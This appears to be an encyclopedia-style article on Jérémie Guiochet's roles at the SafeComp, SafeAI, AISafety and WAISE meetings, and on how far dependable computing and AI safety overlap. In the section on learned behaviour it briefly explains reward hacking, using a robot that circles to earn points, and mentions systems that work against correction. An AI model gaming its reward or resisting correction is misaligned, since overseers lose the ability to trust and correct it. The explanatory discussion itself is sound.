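# Jérémie Guiochet's role in the SafeComp, AISafety and SafeAI research communities

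## Dependable computing, AI safety and the meetings they share

Jérémie Guiochet is a professor of computer science at the University of Toulouse who works on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems. He belongs to the dependable computing and fault tolerance group at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory of the French national research centre, where he studies risk analysis, safety monitoring during operation and testing in virtual worlds. He has chaired SafeComp, a computer safety conference with European roots, and has reviewed papers for SafeAI and AISafety, workshops at large artificial intelligence conferences.

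SafeComp belongs to dependable computing, a field that took shape around the industrial computers of the 1970s. SafeAI and AISafety belong to AI safety, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems. The causes of harm range from perception errors in vehicles to advanced systems that pursue unintended goals. Researchers in the two fields worry about many of the same accidents, but they developed different vocabularies for them.

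### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability is a computer system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard account, which followed more than twenty years of work on terminology. It also provides a test, defining a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Such a test is needed because every real system sometimes fails. Dependability includes availability, reliability, integrity, maintainability and safety, which here means the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. These properties can conflict. For example, making a robot stop whenever it detects a shadow could make it very safe but rarely available.

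Jean-Claude Laprie, the paper's second author, worked in the laboratory where Guiochet now works. He started its dependability research in 1975 and directed the laboratory from 1997 to 2002, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Jean-Claude Laprie*. He also founded Guiochet's group, Dependable Computing and Fault Tolerance, and headed it until 1996, according to the programme of DSN 2016's *Jean-Claude Laprie Session* (2016), a memorial session at a dependability conference.

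The 2004 paper centres on a chain of three terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera with a patch of dead pixels near the edge of its sensor. The patch is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as nothing important falls on that part of the image. When a worker steps into view there, the map in the robot's memory shows empty floor where she is standing, and this wrong entry is an error. If the planning software then uses the map to pick a path through her and the robot hits her, the collision is a failure.

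The chain repeats at every level of a system. When a camera delivers a bad image, that component has failed, and the planning software receives the failure as an external fault. But Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never become failures, either because the system never uses the corrupted part of its state or because redundancy catches the problem. For example, the robot might turn left before it needs the corrupted corner of the map, or a laser scanner might detect the worker and cut the motors.

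Engineers usually break the chain in four ways. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, for instance through better manufacture of the sensor. Fault tolerance avoids failure while a fault is present, as the laser scanner does. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, for instance by testing each camera and replacing the bad ones, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what they are likely to do. Prevention and tolerance make a system trustworthy, while removal and forecasting give people grounds for believing that it is. Tolerance works only against the kinds of fault that the designers assumed, so the scanner does not help if dust in the air blinds it along with the camera.

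Safety engineers apply this thinking to harm. They look for ways a system could hurt someone, reduce them, and give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What learned behaviour changes

Suppose the robot's camera is flawless, and a neural network trained on photographs picks out the people. The network misses a worker crouching behind a large box, because hardly any of the training photographs showed such a scene. No part has broken and no line of code is wrong. One can still speak of a fault, perhaps an omission in the training data, but the term is much less useful to an engineer here than it was for the dead pixels.

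Conventional safety engineering relies on a specification of what each component must do, which reviewers trace through the design and code and test against. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera, which is a large part of the reason for using a learned component at all. Each of the four means of dependability becomes less effective as a result. Design rules can do little to control millions of numerical weights set by training. Removing a fault requires retraining rather than correcting a line of code, and retraining may fix one mistake while introducing others. Testing is hard for any autonomous system, and the description of Guiochet's research at LAAS-CNRS mentions an infinite set of inputs and the impossibility of running hazardous scenarios for real. Forecasting depends on the future resembling the test data. Fault tolerance is the least affected, because a separate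 component can stop the robot without understanding how the network reached its answer.

WAISE's call for papers, *First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2018), said that designing AI systems to operate close to people meant revisiting current safety engineering and legal mechanisms. It named the opacity of learned models as a particular difficulty. AISafety (2019) went further and called the technical foundations of traditional safety engineering "inadequate" for machine-learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy. Calls for papers state such claims without arguing for them, and "inadequate" seems too strong. The foundations include fault tolerance, which still applies, and a definition of failure that suits learned systems rather well.

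That definition matters for the problems that AI safety researchers added to the list. One is reward hacking, in which a system that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward finds a way to collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted. A robot that earns points for every metre it drives without a collision could learn to circle in an empty corner. Reward hacking is a special case of the alignment problem, which is to make AI systems pursue the aims that their designers and users intend. Researchers also ask whether a system will let people interrupt and correct it (corrigibility), and how people can supervise systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult to check piece by piece (scalable oversight).

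The circling robot did exactly what it was rewarded for, and it still failed. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of failure covers such cases because it is based on a system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, and not on the written description of that function. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, which exposes what they call a specification fault. They also warn that people may recognise this kind of failure only after it has happened.

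Their scheme is less useful for a capable system that has learned an aim of its own. It divides human-made faults by whether the people who build or use a system mean harm, so the unwanted aim counts as an honest mistake by the developers. That classification is fair, but it gives no guidance on what to do if the system then works against correction. They did anticipate something similar, since the future challenges they expected included "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, once systems became too complex for people to understand.

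### How the meetings began

SafeComp, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, dates from 1979. Technical Committee 7 of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS TC7) founded it, according to ERCIM News (2026). The conference covers the development, assessment, operation and maintenance of safety-critical computer systems. It runs as a single track, with workshops on narrower subjects the day before.

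WAISE began as one of these workshops in 2018. Its first organisers were Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of the company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. The steering committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a leading voice on the risks of advanced AI, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles.

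SafeAI followed on 27 January 2019 in Honolulu, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The five organisers listed in SafeAI (2018) were Espinoza again, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin. Participants presented 22 papers, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk that helped organise the day. AISafety came in August 2019 in Macao, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Its eight organisers were Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang, Hernández-Orallo, Han Yu, Cynthia Chen, Freddy Lecue and Richard Mallah. The calls do not identify any founders, but Espinoza is the only person on the first organising committees of all three meetings, so he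 is the closest to a common founder.

The organisers wanted a mixed audience. SafeAI's stated aim was to consider AI and safety engineering together, along with the ethical and legal issues, and to connect short-term with long-term concerns. AISafety's organisers wanted to link the problems of present-day systems with research on more capable future ones, up to artificial general intelligence. The workshops' calls for papers included topics from both fields. The first call for each of the three workshops listed "safety standards and certification" directly above "the scalable oversight problem", and also included reward hacking.

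In *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, their opening slides for the 2022 edition of SafeAI, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warned participants that with so many perspectives in one room, they could probably criticise any paper harshly, and asked them to keep the discussion constructive.

WAISE soon leaned more towards engineering than the other two workshops. Its first call listed 29 topics, including value alignment, goal alignment and scalable oversight. The second call (WAISE, 2019) dropped those three and moved standards and certification to the top of the list, but kept reward hacking. SafeAI and AISafety listed corrigibility and the safety of artificial general intelligence, which WAISE had never listed.

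### Which series still run

*Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (2025) covers the eighth WAISE, held in Stockholm. SafeComp (2026) scheduled its 45th edition in Valencia from 22 to 25 September 2026, with the ninth WAISE on the opening day. WAISE was still in the programme that SafeComp issued in July. Two of the seven other workshops also had AI in their titles, one on dependable AI in embedded systems and one on people's overreliance on AI in safety-critical work.

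SafeAI appears to have stopped after February 2023. Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues (2024) list all 35 workshops at the 2024 AAAI conference, and *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* (Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, 2025) lists all 49 at the 2025 conference. Neither list includes SafeAI. There is less evidence for 2026, but the series' website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (SafeAI, 2022), still advertises the 2023 edition.

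The SafeAI workshop held in Rio de Janeiro in 2025, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), is best treated as separate from the older AAAI workshop series of the same name. Its announced topics, including safety-critical systems, overlap with those of the older series, but the announcement mentions no connection with AAAI (SafeAI, 2025). The programme lists Mykola Pechenizkiy as a session chair and Paul Miller as a speaker (SafeAI, 2025), neither of whom was among the organisers of the AAAI workshop in 2019 or 2022.

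AISafety lasted a little longer. It was held jointly with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning in 2023 (*The IJCAI-23 Joint Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023), then on its own in Jeju, South Korea, in August 2024. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that the committee accepted eight of 11 submissions. The workshop is not on the official lists in IJCAI (2025) or IJCAI (2026).

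AI conferences still cover safety. The 2026 IJCAI list includes workshops on safe physical AI, on safe AI agents and on making generative AI reliable. But of the three workshops that set out in 2018 and 2019 to mix the two fields, only WAISE, which is hosted by a safety-engineering conference, had confirmed plans for 2026. A newer workshop, AI-SS (2026), also comes from the dependability side. It is for the community around the European Dependable Computing Conference, and its stated aim is to bridge "the dependability and AI research communities".

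### Committee members and chairs

The researchers on a program committee review the papers submitted to a conference or workshop and advise on which to accept. Organisers of the first SafeAI and AISafety workshops promised two or three reviewers per paper, while WAISE's organisers promised at least three from its second year. All three workshops used single-blind review, in which the reviewers know who wrote a paper but the authors do not know who reviewed it. Each committee member reads a few papers closely and writes an opinion on each, and the organisers usually thank the members by name in the proceedings.

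Committee members join by invitation. SafeComp, for instance, asks anyone who proposes a workshop to supply a tentative list of members. At a full conference, the program chair normally recruits the members, and also assigns papers to reviewers, settles disagreements between them, makes or proposes the final selection and arranges the talks into sessions. The program chair therefore has real influence over what a conference presents, though only among the papers submitted. The general chair is responsible for the event as a whole, which by custom means the place, the dates, the budget and the appointment of other chairs, and usually leaves the choice of papers to the program chair. At small workshops, the organisers usually do both jobs.

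## Guiochet's committee and chairing posts

### SafeComp 2023 in Toulouse

Guiochet's largest role was at the 42nd SafeComp, held in Toulouse from 19 to 22 September 2023. SafeComp listed him as general chair and as one of two program chairs, with Stefano Tonetta of the Italian research institute FBK. He was therefore responsible for the whole event and shared responsibility for choosing its papers. SafeComp does not always combine these jobs. In 2026, Juan-Carlos Ruiz-García was general chair, while Elena Troubitsyna and David de Andrés chaired the program, according to SafeComp's *Welcome to the 45th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security*.

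It is unclear how Guiochet and Tonetta divided the work. The organisers asked authors to send Tonetta their questions about submissions, so he probably handled the correspondence, but either could have made the difficult decisions.

*Computer safety, reliability, and security* (Guiochet, Tonetta and Bitsch, 2023), the main volume of SafeComp proceedings, contains 20 full papers chosen from 100 submissions. SafeComp promised each paper at least three reviewers from a program committee of 54, which included both program chairs. If every submission went out for review, the committee wrote about 300 reviews, or five or six per member. With only one paper in five accepted, the program chairs probably had to choose between papers that reviewers liked, and their judgement matters most in such cases.

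Guiochet had a much smaller part in the sessions themselves. SafeComp's programme for the three main days lists him as chair of only one session, an invited talk by Roberto Di Cosmo on the security of open-source software. Mario Trapp chaired the session on AI safety.

Guiochet, Tonetta and colleagues (2023) edited a separate volume for the workshops on 19 September, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2023 Workshops*. It contains 35 papers from 49 submissions and covers six workshops, including the sixth WAISE.

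Editing the joint workshop volume is a different job from reviewing for WAISE. Each SafeComp workshop has its own program committee, and the editors only compile the papers the workshops have accepted. The five editors in 2023 were the two program chairs, the two workshop chairs (Erwin Schoitsch and Matthieu Roy) and the publication chair (Friedemann Bitsch). They were evidently named as editors because of their conference posts, and Guiochet could have edited the volume without reviewing any WAISE papers.

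He was also an ordinary member of SafeComp's program committee in 2023. He may have served in other years too, but those committee lists have not yet been checked.

### Position papers in 2026

Three years later, Guiochet had another chairing job at SafeComp in Valencia. The *Conference Scientific Program* lists him as chair of all three position-paper sessions on 24 September 2026. A SafeComp position paper presents a new idea, unfinished work or an opinion in at most two pages. Each half-hour session had ten papers, which left about three minutes per paper, so the chair's main task was to keep the speakers to time. The authors answered further questions beside their posters in the afternoon. The subjects ranged from cooling electric vehicles to the difficulty of measuring uncertainty in general-purpose AI.

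A position papers chair has more influence than a session chair because they help decide which papers are accepted. Position papers do not go through full peer review. According to SafeComp's *Call for Position Papers*, the position papers chair and the program chairs screen them lightly for relevance and ability to engage readers. If there are too many, they also consider the time of submission.

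Guiochet was probably position papers chair in 2026, but no document confirms it. The call mentions the post without naming who held it. The list of chairs in the conference announcement includes neither the post nor Guiochet, although the organisers may have filled the post later. Two details hint that he held it. In 2023 António Casimiro was position papers chair and also chaired the position-paper session, so one person has done both jobs before. The organisers also arranged to publish the 2026 papers in an online collection belonging to LAAS-CNRS, Guiochet's laboratory, even though the conference was in Spain.

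### SafeAI and AISafety

Guiochet's confirmed role at the AI workshops is program committee member. He served on SafeAI's committee for four consecutive editions. He was one of 47 listed members in 2020 and one of 41 in 2021. He was listed again in 2022, when SafeAI's *Committees* list had 49 names.

The evidence for the fourth year is a later, undated version of SafeAI's *Committees* page, which lists 53 members, including Guiochet. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' summary of the edition held in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023, lists the same 53 people in the same order in its acknowledgements. Its eight authors are also the eight people named on the undated page as organisers and steering committee. The page therefore belongs to the 2023 edition, the last in the series.

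Guiochet's membership of the program committee for the first SafeAI workshop, in January 2019, is unconfirmed. The organisers listed only their own five names in the call for papers, his not among them, and referred readers to the workshop's website for the program committee.

Guiochet's committee work for AISafety is less well documented. In their summary of the 2024 workshop, Pedroza and colleagues thank 41 committee members, including Guiochet. AISafety is not on IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 or 2026, so there is no known edition after 2024.

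His membership is again unconfirmed for the editions from 2019 to 2023. He was not an organiser of AISafety 2019, 2020, 2021 or 2023, but the calls for those years refer readers to the workshop's website for the program committee. His colleague Hélène Waeselynck records on her LAAS-CNRS page that she was on the AISafety committee from 2019 to 2021, but Guiochet's own page describes his teaching and research and not his committee work.

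Taken together, the confirmed entries put him on the committee of at least one of these two workshops every year from 2020 to 2024.

### The open question of WAISE

Guiochet's membership of the WAISE program committee is unconfirmed for all nine editions from 2018 to 2026. WAISE seems the workshop most likely to involve him, because it takes place at SafeComp and the topics in its first call included monitoring AI systems while they run, one of his main research subjects. That call lists four organisers and six steering committee members, and Guiochet is not among them. As with the other workshops, the organisers put the program committee on a separate website.

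Guiochet's only confirmed connection with WAISE is from 2023, when he chaired the conference that hosted it and co-edited the volume that contains its papers. He may well have reviewed for the workshop at some point, since his research suits it, but that fit is not evidence that he was a committee member.

### The posts year by year

In the table below, "not found" means that no list naming him was found for those years, though he may still have served.

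| Meeting | Year | Post | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeComp | 2023 | General chair | Confirmed | SafeComp, call for papers |
| SafeComp | 2023 | Program co-chair, with Tonetta | Confirmed | SafeComp, call for papers |
| SafeComp | 2023 | Program committee member | Confirmed | SafeComp, call for papers |
| SafeComp | 2023 | Co-editor of the main proceedings | Confirmed | Guiochet and colleagues, main volume |
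| SafeComp | 2023 | Co-editor of the workshop proceedings | Confirmed | Guiochet and colleagues, workshop volume |
| SafeComp | 2023 | Chair of one invited talk | Confirmed | SafeComp, programme |
| SafeComp | 2026 | Chair of three position-paper sessions | Confirmed | SafeComp, programme |
| SafeComp | 2026 | Position papers chair | Not found | SafeComp, call; SafeComp, list of chairs |
| SafeComp | Other years | Program committee member | Not checked | None |
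| SafeAI | 2019 | Program committee member | Not found | SafeAI, call for papers |
| SafeAI | 2020 | Program committee member | Confirmed | SafeAI, committee page |
| SafeAI | 2021 | Program committee member | Confirmed | SafeAI, committee page |
| SafeAI | 2022 | Program committee member | Confirmed | SafeAI, committee page |
| SafeAI | 2023 | Program committee member | Confirmed | SafeAI, committee page; Pedroza and colleagues, summary |
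| AISafety | 2019–2023 | Program committee member | Not found | None |
| AISafety | 2024 | Program committee member | Confirmed | Pedroza and colleagues, summary |
| WAISE | 2018–2026 | Program committee member | Not found | None |

### How much a committee list can prove

People normally join a program committee by accepting an invitation from the organisers. Guiochet's four years on the SafeAI committee also show some continuity, because either he or the organisers could have ended his membership several times. Only 26 of the 47 members in 2020 were on the 2023 list.

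This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because organisers can reuse an old list. In *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, their preface to the proceedings, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) thank 47 committee members for reviewing. These are the same 47 people as in 2020, in the same order. But the 2021 committee page omits ten of them and adds four people who are not thanked in the preface. Someone seems to have copied the 2020 list into the preface, including old affiliations. Guiochet is on both 2021 lists, so there is little reason to doubt that he was a member, but the preface is poor evidence that any particular person it lists reviewed a paper in 2021.

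The lists also do not show how much work each member did. SafeAI 2023 had 48 submissions, each with at least two reviewers, so an equal share for its 53 members would have been about two papers. AISafety 2024 had only 11 submissions, and its organisers had promised two or three reviewers per paper, which makes at most 33 reviews. Unless some papers had extra reviewers, at least eight of the 41 committee members, possibly including Guiochet, had nothing to review, although the organisers thanked all of them for reviewing.

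It is also impossible to tell how he judged the papers he did read, because review was single-blind and the proceedings contain the accepted papers without the reviews. A committee's decision also combines several opinions, so Guiochet may have recommended, opposed or never seen any given paper in the SafeAI proceedings.

Guiochet's committee membership does not show what he thinks about AI risk. A researcher may agree to review for a workshop because he shares its outlook, wants to see more engineering in it, or was asked by a colleague. The organisers alone are responsible for claims in the calls for papers, such as the assessment of traditional safety engineering in AISafety's call.

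## How far the committees and programmes overlap

Guiochet has reviewed papers for SafeComp, a safety-engineering conference, and for two AI workshops, AISafety and SafeAI. How much this connects the two fields depends on how many other people review for both and whether the meetings deal with the same problems.

### The people in both groups

Five of the 54 people on SafeComp's 2023 program committee had also been on SafeAI's 47-member committee in 2020: Guiochet, his LAAS-CNRS colleague Hélène Waeselynck, Philip Koopman, John Favaro of Trust-IT and Michael Paulitsch of Intel. Four of the 54 were also on SafeAI's 53-member committee in 2023: Guiochet, Favaro, Paulitsch and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center. Guiochet, Paulitsch and Pai were also among the 41 reviewers whom Pedroza and colleagues thanked after AISafety 2024.

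Two of these comparisons use data from different years, so they could miss people who joined or left in between. SafeComp's 2020 *Call for Papers* lists 57 committee members, including the same five people. The 2024 call lists 53, of whom only Guiochet and Pai also reviewed for AISafety that year.

| Workshop committee | Members | Also on SafeComp's 2023 committee | Also on SafeComp's committee in the same year |
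|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2020 | 47 | 5 | 5 |
| SafeAI 2023 | 53 | 4 | 4 |
| AISafety 2024 | 41 | 3 | 2 |

Shared members made up a small part of the workshop committee in each same-year comparison, at about 11% in 2020, 8% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. The 2024 figure is for a different workshop, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

The two calls also show that Guiochet was on SafeComp's committee in 2020 and 2024, as well as in 2023. He is the only reviewer in all three same-year overlaps. But John McDermid of the University of York was at least as strong a link between SafeComp and the AI workshops. He was on SafeComp's committee in all three years, helped organise SafeAI in 2020, was on its steering committee in 2023 and co-wrote the organisers' summary of AISafety 2024. As an organiser, McDermid probably had more influence on the AI workshops than Guiochet.

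These counts understate the number of safety engineers at the AI workshops, because most safety engineers are not on SafeComp's committee. SafeAI's 2020 reviewers included Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and Philippa Ryan Conmy of Adelard, a safety consultancy that also employed one of SafeComp's 2023 committee members.

### Engineers, companies and alignment researchers

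SafeAI's 2020 committee was unusually varied. Sixteen of its 47 members listed affiliations with companies, including Renault, NVIDIA, the car-parts maker DENSO and the Airbus subsidiary Apsys. At least four members were known for work on alignment or the control of advanced AI: Stuart Russell, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

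Of the four, only Russell and Yampolskiy were still on SafeAI's list in 2023, and none was on AISafety's in 2024. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, was still an organiser. But by 2024 Guiochet's fellow reviewers came mostly from engineering institutes, industry and university groups working on reliable machine learning. Any contact he had with alignment researchers through these committees was probably greatest in the early years.

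### How selective the workshops were

SafeAI 2021 received 44 submissions. Espinoza and colleagues report that the committee accepted 13 as full papers, 11 as posters and one as a talk, for a full-paper acceptance rate of 29.5% and an overall rate of 56.8%. The 2023 committee accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters from 48 submissions. *SafeAI@AAAI 2020*, a page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, lists 12 session papers and 12 posters but gives neither the number of submissions nor an acceptance rate.

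AISafety had a much higher acceptance rate in 2024, at 72%, but it received only 11 submissions. With so few rejections, its programme depended much more on who submitted than on what the reviewers liked. If a subject is missing from that programme, the committee rejected at most three papers on it.

### Sorting the papers by subject

The next table assigns each paper to one category based on its title. Engineering assurance covers testing, verifying, certifying, monitoring or designing a system so that people can judge whether it is safe enough. Machine-learning robustness covers a model's accuracy, uncertainty and resistance to unusual, noisy or hostile inputs. Alignment or ethics covers a system's goals, side effects and fairness, and who controls it or answers for it. Papers that fit none of these categories count as "other".

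The SafeAI and AISafety rows include posters but not invited talks. The SafeComp row includes full papers and position papers from the main conference if the title mentions AI or a machine-learning method, or if the paper was in the session on AI-based systems. It excludes WAISE and the other workshops, which have their own programmes.

| Meeting | Papers | Engineering assurance | Machine-learning robustness | Alignment or ethics | Other |
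|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2021 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| AISafety 2021 | 18 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| AISafety 2024 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| SafeComp 2026, AI papers | 19 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Titles are a crude guide to a paper's subject, and another reader would classify a few papers differently. *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, for instance, counts here as assurance but could belong under alignment. Moving two or three papers would not change the main contrast between the 2021 workshops, which had a real mixture of subjects, and SafeComp, whose AI papers were overwhelmingly about assurance.

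SafeAI had 13 full papers in 2021, with four in each of the three main categories and one on detecting deepfakes. The assurance papers included one by Ashmore and Alec Banks on whether measures of test coverage are useful for neural networks. One alignment paper covered impact regularisers, penalties meant to stop a system from causing unwanted changes while it pursues its goal. AISafety's programme that year was just as mixed. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* lists a safety case for neural networks running on faulty hardware, a survey of certification work in aviation and Yampolskiy's *Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence*.

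By 2024, AISafety had no papers on alignment or ethics. SafeAI still included alignment work in 2023, when its first session opened with a paper co-written by Russell on learning rewards from several human teachers (dblp, *SafeAI@AAAI 2023*). When SafeAI ended, alignment researchers may therefore have lost the workshop where they more regularly met engineers.

### Language models and agents at SafeComp 2026

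SafeComp was already interested in AI in 2020, when its conference theme was "Safe AI in critical systems". In its 2026 programme, 11 of the 23 full papers and eight of the 30 position papers meet the rule for AI papers. Their subjects include a "safety cage" around satellite and AI-based navigation, the timing of AI software on graphics chips, and ways to check that tests cover the conditions in which a system will operate.

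Five of the 19 papers are about language models or other general-purpose AI. One full paper proposes measures against hidden failures in systems built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Another describes using generative AI to extract requirements from industry safety standards. The position papers cover using language models in engineering, extracting information from clinical reports, and the difficulty of measuring uncertainty in generative tasks.

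No title mentions reward hacking, corrigibility or AI agents (language-model systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision). A paper may discuss these topics without naming them in its title, but none of the three seems to have been a main subject of the conference. The closest paper to research on human oversight is a two-page agenda for teams of people and AI in safety-critical work. The table counts it as "other", along with four papers on AI as an engineering tool.

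### Do ideas cross over?

Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) said in their opening slides for SafeAI 2020, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, that the AI safety community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful". The shared committees and mixed programmes may be signs that this worked and that ideas spread between the fields, or that two groups met at the same events but went on working on different problems.

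Several engineers have taken part in both SafeComp and SafeAI. At SafeAI 2020, three members of SafeComp's committee contributed to the only two papers in the session on assurance cases. Ewen Denney and Pai wrote one with Colin Smith, on how machine-learning components contribute to hazards, and Ibrahim Habli and his co-authors wrote the other, on patterns for safety arguments. Pai later served on SafeAI's committee. Five former SafeAI reviewers (Ashmore, Rasmus Adler, Umut Durak, Fateh Kaakai and Jan Reich) and the SafeAI organiser Mauricio Castillo-Effen had papers at SafeComp 2026. All but Durak had position papers in the sessions that Guiochet chaired.

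But all six of these people work for engineering institutes or for aerospace and defence organisations. None of the four alignment researchers from SafeAI's 2020 committee had a paper at SafeComp 2026, so the overlap seems to be limited to engineers.

The workshop sessions were also less mixed than the programmes as a whole. At SafeAI 2021, all four full papers on alignment were in the last session, on safe autonomous agents. According to SafeAI's programme, José Hernández-Orallo chaired that session, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mallah were the discussants, who had to review the papers critically before the general debate. No safety engineer had a formal part in it. Ashmore was a discussant earlier in the day, for papers on out-of-distribution detection, crash prediction and confidence. The sessions ran one after another, so everyone could attend them all, but the organisers mostly assigned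 discussants who already knew the subject.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a broader case for continuity. They reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, nearly all peer-reviewed, and mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts. They found four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. They matched these to the purposes of the older safety fields of control theory, reliability engineering and cybersecurity, and concluded that AI safety research naturally extends traditional safety practice.

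That conclusion is based on similar interests, and two groups can both care about noisy data without reading each other's work. The review also leaves out online forums such as the AI Alignment Forum, where much alignment research appears, and this biases the sample towards the conclusion. Even so, the conclusion fits the table above. The most common risk in the 383 papers was noise and outliers, and the least common of the eight types was undesirable behaviour, which includes corrigibility. The fields seem to overlap mainly on robustness and only slightly on alignment.

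*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes a position between the two readings. It accepts that many technical parts of AI safety are examples of safety engineering, but argues that treating the whole field as a branch of engineering would exclude some work that belongs in it. On that view, a partial overlap is to be expected and need not mean that either group has ignored the other.

A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in April 2024 brought together experts in avionics, cars, machine learning and safety engineering. In the seminar report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) say that the safety and machine-learning communities had diverged in their approaches to safe AI and needed to combine their efforts. They thank Guiochet among the session chairs and note-takers but attribute no passage to any individual,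 so the statement is not evidence of his own view. The seminar was about vehicles and robots, and the gap they describe is between the safety community and machine learning in general, rather than alignment research.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how alignment researchers have adopted the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan found that every alignment article they surveyed drew on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. But they argue that the alignment version has lost much of the original's content and concentrates on the decision to deploy a system instead of the system's whole life. Habli was on SafeComp's committee in 2020, 2023 and 2024 and has published at SafeAI, so he knows both settings, though he is judging alignment researchers by his own field's standards.

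The evidence suggests that safety engineers exchange ideas with researchers on robust machine learning, while safety engineers and alignment researchers seem mostly to attend the same events with little exchange.

### What would settle the question

Joint authorship would be better evidence than committee lists, because people who write a paper together have to agree on a problem and a method. For example, according to dblp's *39th SAFECOMP 2020*, Reich co-wrote a paper on safety monitors for systems that combine software and machinery with Yiannis Papadopoulos, who was on SafeComp's committee in 2023. Both men are safety engineers, so the paper links the two committees but hardly the two fields. A stronger case is a paper at AISafety 2021, also about robustness, on the reliability of image and other classifiers. Its authors included Banks, from the British defence laboratory, and Xiaowei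 Huang, a machine-learning researcher and one of the workshop's organisers.

No one seems to have counted such links systematically for dependable computing and AI safety. The closest study covers the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each by its keywords and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which suggests that the connection depends on a few people.

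That last figure should be applied cautiously to people like Guiochet. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the usual structure of research networks, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone. The divide also looks less sharp than the headline number suggests, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields.

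A similar study could label papers from SafeComp, WAISE, SafeAI and AISafety as dependability or AI safety, map their co-authors, and compare the number of links between the fields with the number in shuffled networks. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence. The safety-case example supports their choice, since researchers there cited the older field but left out much of its method. Citations would be informative only if someone read how each paper uses the work it cites.

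## Dependability methods in Guiochet's papers

In his papers, Guiochet applies methods from dependable computing to machine learning, so they are better evidence than his committee posts of ideas passing between the fields. Most of this work concerns safety monitors, which watch a system while it runs, or safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He wrote the papers with colleagues and doctoral students, so the ideas are not his alone.

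### From laser scanners to neural networks

A safety monitor rejects an output or triggers a safe reaction when it detects danger. It is a form of fault tolerance, and engineers traditionally start designing one by analysing what could go wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Guiochet co-wrote, gives the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers turn this aim into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. The rule is simple to check and does not depend on the software that steers the robot.

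This method works less well for the emergency brake of a self-driving car. The car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser cannot distinguish the two. A monitor that stopped the car for every object would make it almost unusable. A simple rule cannot detect a pedestrian from raw camera pixels either. Only the neural network can do that, so the monitor has to check whether the network is right.

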